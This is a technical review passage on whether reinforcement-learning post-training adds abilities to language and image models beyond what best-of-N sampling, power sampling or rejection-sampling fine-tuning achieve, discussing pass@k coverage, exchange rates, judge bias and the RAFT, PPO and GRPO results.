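The pretrained model solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once but none of them reliably, while the post-trained model solved 56.0% at least once. So a shopper who wants one purchase made correctly would choose the post-trained model.

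In the Gemma family, the number of attempts at which the pretrained model overtakes the post-trained one fell with model size, from more than 128 for the smallest model on WebShop to about three for the 31B model. With a perfect selector, matching one attempt from the post-trained 31B model therefore takes at most about three from the pretrained one. It would take more with a practical selector. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models store more kinds of behaviour and so have more to lose in post-training. They also found that coverage fell most steeply in Gemma and least in Qwen3.5, so the most quoted figures come from the family with the steepest loss.

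### Reading the sharpening tax

To compare many models without inspecting every curve, Oh and colleagues summarise how much a model gains from further attempts:

S(N) = average over k = 1, …, N − 1 of (pass@N − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The calibrated sharpening tax is S for the pretrained model minus S for the post-trained one. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. An estimate from eight attempts on half of the tasks predicted the tax at 32 attempts on the other half, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

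A positive tax does not always mean that coverage fell. Suppose a pretrained model solves each task in 10% of its attempts and post-training raises this to 50%. The post-trained model has higher coverage at every number of attempts, and both models solve practically every task within 128. But the pretrained model gains more from retrying, so S(128) is 0.079 for it and 0.016 for the post-trained model, a tax of 0.063. Oh and colleagues explain that the tax combines lost coverage with faster success. The count of 36 therefore does not measure how often the pretrained model overtook the post-trained one.

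### What the agent comparison leaves open

Oh and colleagues wrote a harness for the pretrained models only. This program describes the available tools to the model, turns its text into tool calls, and cuts it off when it starts to invent the tool's reply. It contains no solved examples. In one test of eight pretrained models on BFCL, six scored zero without the harness, and adding it raised the average pass@32 of the eight from 15% to 49%. The harness lowered the post-trained models' scores on average, so the team ran them with each benchmark's standard set-up.

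This is a reasonable way to test what a pretrained model can do, since a misplaced bracket reveals little about planning. It also means that some of the difference between the models without a harness came from knowledge of the format. The problem extends beyond agents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a pretrained model, notes that the quality and length of the worked examples in a prompt can substantially change such models' mathematics scores. Yue and colleagues gave their base policies no examples, which probably lowered pass@1 and made RL's gain at one attempt look larger.

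Oh and colleagues also switched off the post-trained models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. They count attempts rather than words, so thinking would have given the post-trained models more computation per attempt. But many developers train their models to think first, so switching it off removes part of what post-training is meant to provide. When they switched thinking on for two models on BFCL, both improved, and the pretrained models still caught up at large N. Nobody has shown that the same holds on WebShop, where the gap was largest.

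The most important limitation for a comparison with RL is that the released models had been through much more than RL. Developers may have combined supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RL in undisclosed proportions. The 42 comparisons therefore measure the effect of post-training as a whole, starting from an earlier stage of training than RL normally does.

A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates RL. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through general post-training, on two puzzle games for 200 steps, with five runs per method:

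| Game | Method | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Before RL | 20.7% | 76.6% |
| Sokoban | PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% |
| Sokoban | PPO with adaptive temperature | 61.1% | 69.7% |
| FrozenLake | Before RL | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| FrozenLake | PPO | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| FrozenLake | PPO with adaptive temperature | 65.0% | 80.0% |

PPO and GRPO each raised accuracy but reduced coverage in both games. The adaptive version keeps a running estimate of how often the policy solves each puzzle. It samples at a higher temperature on puzzles the policy keeps failing and at a lower one on those it has mastered. This recovered part of the lost coverage and improved pass@1, so at least some of the loss comes from how RL gathers its samples. Coverage still stayed below its starting level in every average over runs.

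Agent tasks also limit the practical use of pass@N. An operator who wants the best of 128 shopping sessions must be able to undo the other 127, or else run all 128 in a simulator and repeat the best one in the real shop. If the model succeeds on the first attempt, the operator can run a single session in the real shop without a simulator or any way to undo it.

### Sharpening a model without training it

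If RL mostly makes a model's likely answers more likely, another procedure should be able to do the same without rewards. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to sample from the base policy's distribution raised to a power α, which gives more weight to responses that were already probable. They used α = 4, so a response twice as probable as another under the base policy becomes 16 times as probable.

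Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens the probabilities of each word separately, without accounting for what can follow. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation. Opening B has a probability of 60%, divided equally among three continuations. At the temperature that corresponds to α = 4, the model chooses A only 16% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution selects A 84% of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete solution. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution therefore favours reasoning that ends well over openings that only look promising.

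Nobody can sample directly from the power distribution, since that would require summing over all possible responses. Karan and Du instead approximate it one block at a time. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens (words or parts of words). The procedure then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there. It decides at random whether to keep the new version, with better odds for text that is more probable under the power distribution. After ten proposals, it moves on to the next block. The procedure uses no reward model, checker or training data.

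They compared this with GRPO trained on a set of competition problems, MATH. The table gives single-answer accuracy on 500 held-out problems from the same set and on HumanEval, a coding test on which GRPO had not trained:

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
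| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% |

For the Qwen model, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500. Low temperature alone achieved 67% without extra compute, so when a study compares an RL-trained model only with ordinary sampling, lowering the temperature could achieve most of the gain it reports for RL. WebGPT's lesson about tuning the base policy also applies here. The Phi results are less informative because GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at coding. Power sampling's 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval therefore largely reflects an unsuccessful RL run.

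Karan and Du estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, or about 6,000 tokens per answer, compared with 671 for the GRPO model. Their formula is an approximation suited to long texts, and including the term it omits and the model's first draft raises the multiple to about 12. The multiple also rises with length, because each proposal rewrites half of the text on average. At the same settings, an answer of 16,384 tokens, the limit in Yue and colleagues' tests, would require more than 200 times as many tokens as one ordinary sample of that length. Later work includes a low-latency version of the method and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

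For short answers, power sampling takes about as much compute as best-of-8 or best-of-16, and it doesn't need a selector. It relies instead on probable answers being correct. When a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, power sampling makes that answer even more likely, and only a reward or a checker could correct it.

### A task where sampling does not catch up

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, report a much larger advantage for RL. They used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B to write programs that draw a described scene. The reward was zero if the program would not run. Otherwise it was based on how closely the drawing matched the description, as scored by SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. On a test of colours, positions and counts, graded by a separate judge model, the score rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of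 100.

The team then drew N programs from checkpoints at several points in training and recorded the best SigLIP score among them. Later checkpoints scored higher at every N they measured, but their lead shrank as N grew. Straight lines fitted to the leads reached zero between 10^6 and 10^8 samples. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, by contrast, the curves crossed at hundreds of samples.

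These numbers are extrapolations. The comparison began from the checkpoint at step 30, so it leaves out whatever the first 30 steps contributed. The team plotted scores from the same SigLIP model that supplied the reward, so a higher score could reflect a better drawing or one that exploits SigLIP's errors. The separate judge's scores suggest that much of the improvement was real, but the team did not use that judge in the best-of-N comparison.

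Chen and colleagues also describe the crossing as the number of candidates that sampling would need to match RL. At the crossing, however, both models draw the same number of samples. A single sample from the trained model scores lower than the best of a million from it, so the early checkpoint would need fewer than 10^6 to 10^8 samples to match a single one, and possibly far fewer.

Sampling could still plausibly do badly here because a good drawing needs many parts, and the trained model learned to build objects from more of them. In the paper's example, a motorcycle had four levels at step 30 and eight parts at step 900. If a model gets each of eight parts right 20% of the time, independently, it gets all eight right about once in 390,000 attempts. If training raises the rate for each part to 80%, the whole drawing is right 17% of the time. Because the reward gives credit for partial success,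 RL can improve the parts long before any sample gets everything right.

### When training cannot escape low coverage

RL with a right-or-wrong reward has no intermediate signal. GRPO updates the policy using reward differences within a group of responses, so a group of eight failures gives no signal about correctness. If the base policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, more than 99% of its groups of eight contain only failures.

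Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, turned this difficulty into theorems. They study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer and each prompt has exactly one correct response. Let α be the base policy's probability of giving that response. If α is not too small, a version of policy gradient, the family of algorithms to which PPO and GRPO belong, can raise the probability to 1 − ε. The number of responses it must have checked grows roughly as

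1/α + 1/ε

multiplied by a factor for how hard the right words are to tell apart. The term 1/α is also about the number of samples that best-of-N with a perfect selector needs to find the answer. Training pays for that search in advance and then gives the answer in one sample.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use the term "base model barrier" for the limit set by prompts on which the base policy does no better than random guessing. With V possible words at each of L steps, a random guess is right once in V^L attempts, so ten options at each of 20 steps would mean 10^20 guesses. To bring the average error below the share of such prompts, RL may need a number of checks that grows as fast as V^L. The researchers also prove that in the worst case no other algorithm that learns only from final outcomes can do much better.

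A process reward removes the barrier by marking whether the response is correct so far, so the search can fix the first word before it tries the second. The largest term in the number of checks then falls from V^L to V · L, or from 10^20 to 200 in the example. The base policy needs only a reasonable chance of choosing the next correct word. If that chance is 50% at each of 20 steps, the whole correct response appears about once in a million samples, but a step-by-step search finds it after about 40 tries. An operator with a perfect step checker could run the same search when using the model, without any training, so the advantage comes from the checker and not from RL.

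The lower bounds concern the worst case. In real tasks many responses are correct, and training changes all the layers of a network, so training on some problems may help with others that the base policy never solves. The paper's measurements on Qwen3-8B still fit the theory. Post-training raised the probability of correct answers on much of MATH500, but on the hardest problems the estimated probability was zero both before and after post-training.

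### What would count as a new ability

Some researchers report that RL can go beyond the base policy. Among these reports, Oh and colleagues list *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged RL training, and a 2026 study of "grokking", in which a model suddenly masters a task after a long time without progress. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the same conclusion using a curriculum, which orders the training problems to help the model reach harder ones. The theory gives some support to both curricula and longer training. Practice on easier problems can raise the model's chance of solving a harder one until its samples begin to include successes, and a longer run leaves time for this to happen. Yue and colleagues studied shorter runs on fixed sets of problems and left open whether scaling up RL would change their result.

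Part of the disagreement is about words. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so a base policy can in principle produce any solution, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with enough attempts. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the base policy would need. If it would need 100 and the operator has a checker, RL has saved computation. If it would need a billion, the difference between making an answer likelier and adding a new one has no practical meaning, and it is fair to say that RL taught the model to solve the problem.

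Evidence that a problem is newly solved therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers tested the base policy. If it fails all 128 attempts, its true success probability could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate it would succeed about once every 44 attempts. After 1,024 failures in a row, the upper limit is 0.3%. Researchers also need to use a prompt format that suits the base policy. Without the harness, six of the eight pretrained models in Oh and colleagues' test would have seemed unable to solve any BFCL task.

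## Image generators: a measured exchange rate

A practical selector is easier to test on image generators than on language models, and its results are easier for people to check. Developers have released several image models together with RL-trained versions, so researchers can draw as many samples as they like from both. A person can see within seconds whether a picture shows a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza, while checking a long written answer can take many minutes.

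These generators start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. The base policy and its RL-trained version can therefore start from identical noise, which removes some of the random variation from a comparison.

### The models and the test

Most of the evidence concerns Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adapted GRPO to models of this type and used the GenEval benchmark as the reward. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. Training used groups of 24 images per prompt and a KL penalty of β = 0.04. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other RL methods that reach 0.95 to 0.97 from the same base model.

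Those scores use the measure that RL optimised, and selection can raise it too. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) notes that best-of-2,048 sampling raised the score of another image model, SANA 1.5, from 0.81 to 0.96 without RL. The paper measures the exchange rate between Stable Diffusion and its public Flow-GRPO version on 398 new prompts. Of these, 258 describe harder combinations of objects that the GenEval detector can recognise, such as three books and four bottles. The other 140 describe everyday objects that it cannot recognise, so RL never rewarded the model for drawing them.

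The selector was InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also accepts images. Its score for each image was the probability it assigned to "yes" on a single yes-or-no question about whether the image matched the prompt. Two other models judged the result. A VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. A detector judge applied GenEval's rules using a different object detector. An image counted as correct only if both judges passed it.

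Before generating any test image, Bhatnagar wrote down the selector, the value of N (16) and a single main test. The plan also included tuning the base policy by choosing the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, that gave the highest best-of-16 accuracy on a separate set of prompts. The plan is time-stamped but kept in a private repository, which gives outsiders less assurance than a public registry would. Still, few comparisons of RL and best-of-N have fixed their main test in advance.

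### One RL image against several base images

| What the user receives | Correct, according to both automatic judges |
|---|---|
| One image from the base policy | 41.2% |
| Best-of-16 from the base policy, VLM selector | 58.8% |
| One image from the RL-trained model | 68.0% |
| Best-of-16 from the base policy, perfect selector | 75.6% |
| Best-of-16 from the RL-trained model, VLM selector | 77.8% |

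With a perfect selector, the base policy matches one RL image at N = 7.5 (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0), a value interpolated between whole numbers. With the VLM selector, it does not match one RL image with up to 32 images. In the main test, best-of-16 scored 9.3 points below one RL image (interval 5.7 to 12.8), and best-of-32 reached only 60.3%. Sixteen base images included a correct one for 75.6% of prompts, so the VLM selector missed a correct image for about 17% of all prompts.

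Selecting with a VLM adds information that the RL run never used, so this test helps a practitioner choose between the methods. Measuring how much RL gained from its reward requires using the same reward to select images. On the 258 prompts with familiar objects, best-of-16 using the GenEval reward to select was correct 43.2% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a single RL image. RL clearly gained more from the reward than selection did. Training may average out some of the reward's one-off errors, as it may have in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the detector judge resembles the reward.

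The result was different for images containing written text, where the reward is a program that reads the text in the image and compares it with the requested text. The exchange rate was 5.6 when this reward selected the samples and 3.3 with a perfect selector. Only the VLM judge scored these images. Selecting from a handful of samples with the text reward could therefore replace RL, which the GenEval reward did not achieve at N = 32.

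Other pairs of models gave similar results. With a perfect selector, the exchange rate was 5.2 for Stable Diffusion trained with a different RL method, DiffusionNFT, and 6.4 for another base model, FLUX.1-dev, and its RL-trained version. However, best-of-16 matched a Flow-GRPO version trained without a KL penalty, which was correct on only 58.1% of the prompts. So a different RL run can change the result of the comparison even when the base policy and the reward stay the same.

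### What people saw

On the main test, best-of-16 scored 9.6 points below RL with the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points above it with the VLM judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore had people check one best-of-16 image and one RL image for every prompt. The three labellers were not authors and did not know which model had made each image. They marked each part of the prompt as true or false, and an image counted as correct only if every part was true. Two of them labelled the same 100 images separately and agreed on 98.

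People judged 75.9% of the RL images and 70.4% of the best-of-16 images correct, a gap of 5.5 points. This check was not in the original plan, and the gap is not significant after correcting for the number of tests. A repeat with its own plan and newly generated images found a gap of 6.5 points (interval 2.0 to 11.1). The lead of one RL image over the best of sixteen therefore seems real, but smaller than the main test suggested.

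A better selector might remove the gap. With a selector almost five times as large, the gap that people saw in the repeat fell to 2.3 points, and its interval included zero. Part of that improvement may have been luck, because the larger selector was less than one point better on the automatic judges' scores, averaged over all possible sets of 16 images.

### Prompts that ask for a position

The average hides two very different results. In the study, 79 prompts asked for a spatial position, such as one object to the left of another, and 319 did not. The table shows how far the selected base image was ahead of one RL image, in percentage points, when people judged both:

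| Selector for the base policy | No position | Position |
|---|---|---|
| VLM, N = 16 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| VLM, N = 16, repeat | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger VLM, N = 16 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Both automatic judges, N = 8 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Both automatic judges, N = 32 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, N = 8 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

With every selector, the base policy matches or slightly beats RL on prompts that don't specify a position, but RL leads by 34 to 48 points on prompts that do. The six rows share prompts and many images, so they are not independent experiments.

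The last row comes from a search in which a labeller looked through up to eight base images until one was correct. When the prompt didn't specify a position, three base images included a correct one about 76% of the time, as often as a single RL image was correct. When the prompt did specify a position, eight base images included a correct one for 51.9% of prompts, compared with 92.4% for one RL image. This search may favour the base policy, which had up to eight chances to benefit from a labeller's mistake while the RL image had one, so RL's lead on prompts with positions is more convincing.

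On position prompts, the base policy's main problem is coverage, which a better selector can do little to fix. Bhatnagar mentions earlier research that attributed the problem partly to the captions used to train image models, which rarely describe positions. RL also seems to change the layout of a picture more than its details. The early generation steps set the coarse layout. On 33 prompts where RL helped a lot, using the RL-trained model for the first 8 of the 40 steps and the base policy for the other 32 kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept 30%.

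RL did worse than best-of-16 on prompts that asked for two kinds of object in stated numbers. People judged 18.3% of the RL images correct, compared with 36.7% of the best-of-16 images. This may be because the RL training prompts asked for only one count at a time, but the study did not test that explanation.

The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Position prompts make up 19.8% of this test and 18.1% of GenEval. Based on the human results for the VLM selector, the methods would tie if only about 4% to 6% of prompts asked for a position. An operator whose users rarely ask for positions could reasonably choose best-of-16 on accuracy alone.

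### Prompts that only one model solves

The exchange rate assumes that the base model can match the RL-trained model if it generates enough images. To test this, Bhatnagar drew up to 128 images per prompt from each model and had a person check every prompt that only one model seemed to solve. Both models solved 362 of the 398 prompts, and neither solved 13. The RL-trained model alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3 (or 5, after the labellers agreed on rules for unclear colours and counts).

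With 1,024 attempts, the base policy solved 10 of the 20 prompts. On those 10, it succeeded about once in several hundred images, and RL made success much more frequent. Eight of the ten unsolved prompts asked for both a position and unusual colours, such as the green laptop and the pink pizza. After 1,024 failures, the base policy's success rate on each unsolved prompt is probably below 0.3%, though the person checked only images that both judges had passed and may have missed a few correct ones. An operator who has to answer a request can't rely on sampling in place of RL for these ten prompts.

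With a perfect selector, RL's lead shrank from 26.8 points at one image each to 11.8 points at 32 each. On the 156 prompts that were hard for at least one model, RL was still 14.1 points ahead at 128 images each. In the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, by contrast, the base policies eventually overtook their RL-trained versions.

The size of the gains also doesn't fit the idea that RL only reweights the base policy's output. The KL-regularised optimum for a right-or-wrong reward would multiply the odds of a correct image by the same factor, e^(1/β), on every prompt. In the experiment, the odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied much more between prompts than chance can explain, and it was larger where the base policy was weak. With a single factor, the RL-trained model's accuracy would have been 61.5%, but it was 68.0%. These results suggest that training on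 some prompts improved the model on others, which selecting among samples can't do. They are not an exact test of the theory, because the real reward gave partial credit and the training applied its KL penalty at each denoising step.

### Why the automatic judges disagreed

People's labels make it possible to calculate each judge's errors separately for the two methods. These figures come from the 796 images in the first human check:

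| | Best-of-16 | One RL image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to people | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Detector judge: correct images passed | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| Detector judge: wrong images passed | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Detector judge: all images passed | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| VLM judge: correct images passed | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| VLM judge: wrong images passed | 34.7% | 18.8% |
| VLM judge: all images passed | 77.1% | 76.6% |

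The detector judge wrongly rejects about one in five correct best-of-16 images but only one in ten correct RL images, which inflates RL's real lead of 5.5 points to 10.8.

Most of the difference comes from colours. The detector judge finds each object and then names its colour with the same classifier as the GenEval reward. RL had trained the model on that reward, so the model may have learned to paint colours that the classifier recognises easily. A correct image from the base model with a less typical shade of pink would be more likely to fail. However, replacing the classifier with one trained elsewhere removed only part of the bias, so naming the colour of each detected object seems to favour RL whichever classifier is used. The reward was the most biased judge. On prompts with familiar objects, it gave gaps of 15 to 17 points where people saw gaps of 6 to 7.

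The VLM judge makes the opposite mistake. It recognises correct images from both methods equally well, but it passes about a third of the wrong best-of-16 images and less than a fifth of the wrong RL images, because best-of-16 selects for wrong images that look correct. Suppose a base policy draws a correct image 20% of the time, a deceptive image (one that is wrong but looks correct to a VLM) 5% of the time, and an obviously wrong image 75% of the time. A similar VLM judge would pass only 6% of the wrong images in a random sample. But best-of-16 returns an obviously wrong image only when all 16 are obviously wrong, which happens 1% of the time. If the selector scores deceptive images as highly as correct ones, it returns a deceptive one about 20% of the time, and the judge would pass about 95% of the wrong images that best-of-16 returns.

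The real selector and judge don't share all their mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it still hid the whole gap. Changing the judge helped only a little. A VLM from another family and one four times as large also passed about a third of the wrong best-of-16 images in both human checks. The main test required both judges to pass an image. This rule rejected most of the wrong images but kept the detector judge's bias towards RL, and it gave a gap of 10.1 points on the same 796 images.

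A test on random images can reveal the bias towards RL. On 80 prompts that a person had labelled earlier, the two judges together passed 90% of the correct RL images but only 78% of the correct images drawn at random from the base policy. But such a test can miss the VLM judge's leniency, because that comes from selection. Bhatnagar recommends having people check the images that best-of-N selected, or using a judge that resembles neither the RL reward nor the selector.

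### Gains that persist, shrink or reverse

Both models can also draw N images each. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with versions trained by up to four RL methods, using as many as 128 images per prompt. What happened to RL's lead depended on the task. When people's preferences were the target, with a learned model of those preferences as the judge, the lead stayed about the same as N grew. For written text it shrank but remained positive. On GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, it reversed for all four methods. The scores for the public Flow-GRPO model run from 0 to 1:

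| Images drawn by each model | Base policy | RL-trained | RL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | +0.055 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | +0.036 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | +0.009 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | −0.002 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | −0.019 |

The best of four images from the base policy scores well above a single RL image, so the exchange rate here is at most four base images per RL image. The RL policy's lead disappears when each policy generates about 30 images, but that figure compares them at equal sample counts, so it doesn't measure the exchange rate.

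To explain the reversal, Wang and Ying compare the two models quantile by quantile. For a given prompt, Q(u) is the score that a share u of a model's images do not exceed, so Q(0.5) is the median. Let ΔQ(u) be the RL-trained model's Q(u) minus the base policy's, averaged over prompts. RL's lead when both models use best-of-N is then

A(N) = ∫ ΔQ(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weight N · u^(N−1) is the density of the winner's quantile, which also appears in the KL calculation. At N = 1, every quantile counts equally. As N grows, nearly all the weight moves to the highest quantiles.

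Suppose nine in ten of the base policy's images score 0.3 and the rest score 0.9. After RL, nine in ten score 0.5 and the rest 0.8. RL has raised the lower 90% of the distribution by 0.2 and reduced the top 10% by 0.1. The chance that none of N images comes from the top 10% is 0.9^N, so

A(N) = 0.2 × 0.9^N − 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^N)

RL leads by 0.17 at N = 1 and by 0.03 at N = 8, but it falls behind from N = 11 and trails by 0.04 at N = 16, where the top tenth carries 81% of the weight. Someone who looked only at single images would see a large improvement and miss the later reversal.

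The formula is an identity, so it shows where to look for a reversal but doesn't explain why RL would damage the top of the distribution. Wang and Ying rule out two simple explanations. Stopping RL early did not help, since earlier checkpoints of two RL-trained models fell behind the base policy at just N = 4. Reduced variety alone doesn't explain the reversal either, because a model trained with their own objective, QUPO, produced less varied images than the base policy and still scored higher at N = 128. Prompt complexity did matter. On prompts with nine or ten separate requirements, RL hardly changed the score of a single image, and all four methods scored below the base policy at N = 128.

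These results need some caution because the score used to evaluate the images also selects them. The test therefore measures what a perfect selector for that score could achieve, and if the search finds a wrong image that the judge accepts, it counts as a success. The reversal remained for both RL methods in an additional test where one VLM selected the images and another judged them. But VLMs from different families shared many mistakes in Bhatnagar's study, and no person checked the images here. The base policy may benefit more from such mistakes because it produces more wrong images for the selector to find. Conversely, the rule by which RL stayed ahead at every N in Bhatnagar's study is biased towards RL. The prompts also differed, so it remains unclear how much of the reversal people would see.

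### What applies to language models

The quantile formula does not depend on the samples being images, so it holds for any model whose samples receive a score. It can also describe the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues. On problems that the base policy solved occasionally and the RL-trained model never solved, RL had removed the highest-scoring part of the base policy's distribution.

The warning about judges probably matters more for language than for images. In most language experiments, the same reward model trains the RL policy and selects for best-of-N. A judge that resembles this model could therefore favour either method, and nobody can tell which without human labels for the selected responses. These experiments often report small differences, which could easily come from the judge, since the judges here were off by about five points in the first human check.

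The exchange rate of 7.5 does not transfer to language models, because it depends on this reward, this RL run and a test in which a fifth of the prompts specify the position of objects. A language model's average could also combine requests where three samples are enough with others where a thousand are not, so it would help if researchers reported the rate for each kind of request. They would have to decide what counts as a success, because chat responses are usually better or worse rather than correct or incorrect. Counting samples is also a less fair comparison for text, because RL can make a language model's answers much longer, while an image takes the same computation from the base policy as from its Flow-GRPO version.

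People also have a harder time choosing among texts than among images. A user can glance at three pictures and keep the correct one, which worked as well as RL on prompts that didn't specify a position. Choosing among three proofs or legal summaries may take as long as writing one, so best-of-N for language depends much more on an automatic selector.

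## Training on the selected samples

Best-of-N needs N samples for every query, so comparing it with one sample from an RL-trained model mixes a difference in method with a difference in inference compute. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning removes the difference in inference compute by training the model to imitate its best samples, after which it needs only one sample per query. It uses the same reward model as RL but no RL algorithm, so if an RL-trained model does better after the same number of training samples, the RL algorithm is the likely reason.

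### The loop

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning repeats a short cycle:

1. Take a batch of prompts and draw K responses to each from the current model.
2. Score every response with a reward model or a checker.
3. Keep the best response to each prompt, or every correct one.
4. Train the model to imitate the kept responses with the ordinary supervised loss.
5. Start again with the updated model.

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) named the method reward-ranked fine-tuning, or RAFT, and many later papers use that name. They used 2,048 prompts per round, K between 8 and 32, and two passes over the selected responses. With K at 16 or 32, the reward stopped rising after 10 to 12 rounds.

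In principle, each round multiplies the effective N. If a model imitated best-of-8 perfectly, best-of-8 from the new model would match best-of-64 from the original, because the best of eight group winners is the best of all 64 samples. Three rounds would reach best-of-512 with 24 samples per prompt.

Real training falls far short of this. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Best-of-8 from the starting model had an average reward of 2.48, while one sample from the model trained with K = 8 reached only 2.14 after all its rounds. With K = 32, best-of-32 from the starting model had an average reward of 3.43, and one sample from the trained model reached 2.29. An operator who can generate eight samples per query would therefore get a higher reward from best-of-8 on the starting model than from one sample of either trained model.

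### RAFT against PPO

In the same experiment, the main RAFT model, trained with K = 32, had an average reward of 2.29, compared with 2.08 for the main PPO model and 2.16 for a PPO model with a lighter KL penalty. In a human evaluation on 100 prompts, RAFT won 66 comparisons against the main PPO model, lost 14 and tied 20. Against the model with the lighter penalty, it won 44, lost 32 and tied 24, a win rate of 56% if each tie counts as half a win.

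The comparison was not equal. PPO needed four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network), which was more than the hardware could hold, so the team used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. RAFT loads one model at a time, so the team could train all the parameters. The team also didn't fix the number of samples for the two methods. RAFT with K = 32 generated at least 650,000 responses and took about 7 hours, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours. The result shows that RAFT was the better choice on those eight graphics cards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

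If rewards follow a normal distribution, the scores for best-of-8 and best-of-32 imply that best-of-5 from the starting model would roughly match the average reward of the main PPO model, and best-of-7 would roughly match that of the RAFT model. These are proxy rewards, and the sampling settings may have differed, but both estimates are close to the earlier estimate of four samples for WebGPT.

### What imitation leaves out

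A basic policy gradient, known as REINFORCE, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by the response's reward. If the reward is 1 for kept responses and 0 for discarded ones, the update is the same as supervised training on the kept responses. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* therefore describes RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE. Compared with PPO or GRPO, it lacks the following:

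- **Negative examples.** If one of four responses is correct, RAFT makes that response more probable and ignores the others. GRPO also pushes down the three wrong ones. Under RAFT, they become less probable only because probabilities must add up to 1.
- **Importance weights.** After the first update on a batch, the model is no longer the one that produced the samples. PPO and GRPO multiply each word's contribution by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when sampled, and clip this ratio. If a word in a good response has gone from 20% to 30%, the ratio is 1.5, and a limit of 1.2 stops further pushing. RAFT keeps imitating the word.
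- **Frequent fresh samples.** RL usually draws new responses after a few updates. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can train on a large set that an older model generated, although nothing prevents a developer from using small batches.

Testing these parts separately can show which of them produces RL's advantage.

### The comparison at equal samples

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. RAFT and GRPO each used 1,024 prompts per iteration and four responses per prompt. The team also tested RAFT++, which adds importance weights and clipping to RAFT but still learns only from the highest-scoring responses. The table gives the average single-sample accuracy on three benchmarks:

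| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model, while RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. Most of GRPO's advantage over plain imitation therefore came from correcting for outdated samples, and little from negative examples. PPO was not meaningfully better than RAFT on the Qwen model.

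The base policy's score may understate the model's ability, because the team sampled at a temperature of 1.0. At that setting, the Qwen model solved 41.3% of MATH500, compared with 77.4% after RAFT. Karan and Du found that a low temperature alone raised the same model's score to 69.0%. Much of the improvement from every method in the table may therefore come from sharpening the base policy, which would help explain why the choice of algorithm made so little difference.

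Importance weights improved RAFT only when combined with clipping. Without clipping, they made it worse, probably because a few words with very large weights dominated the updates.

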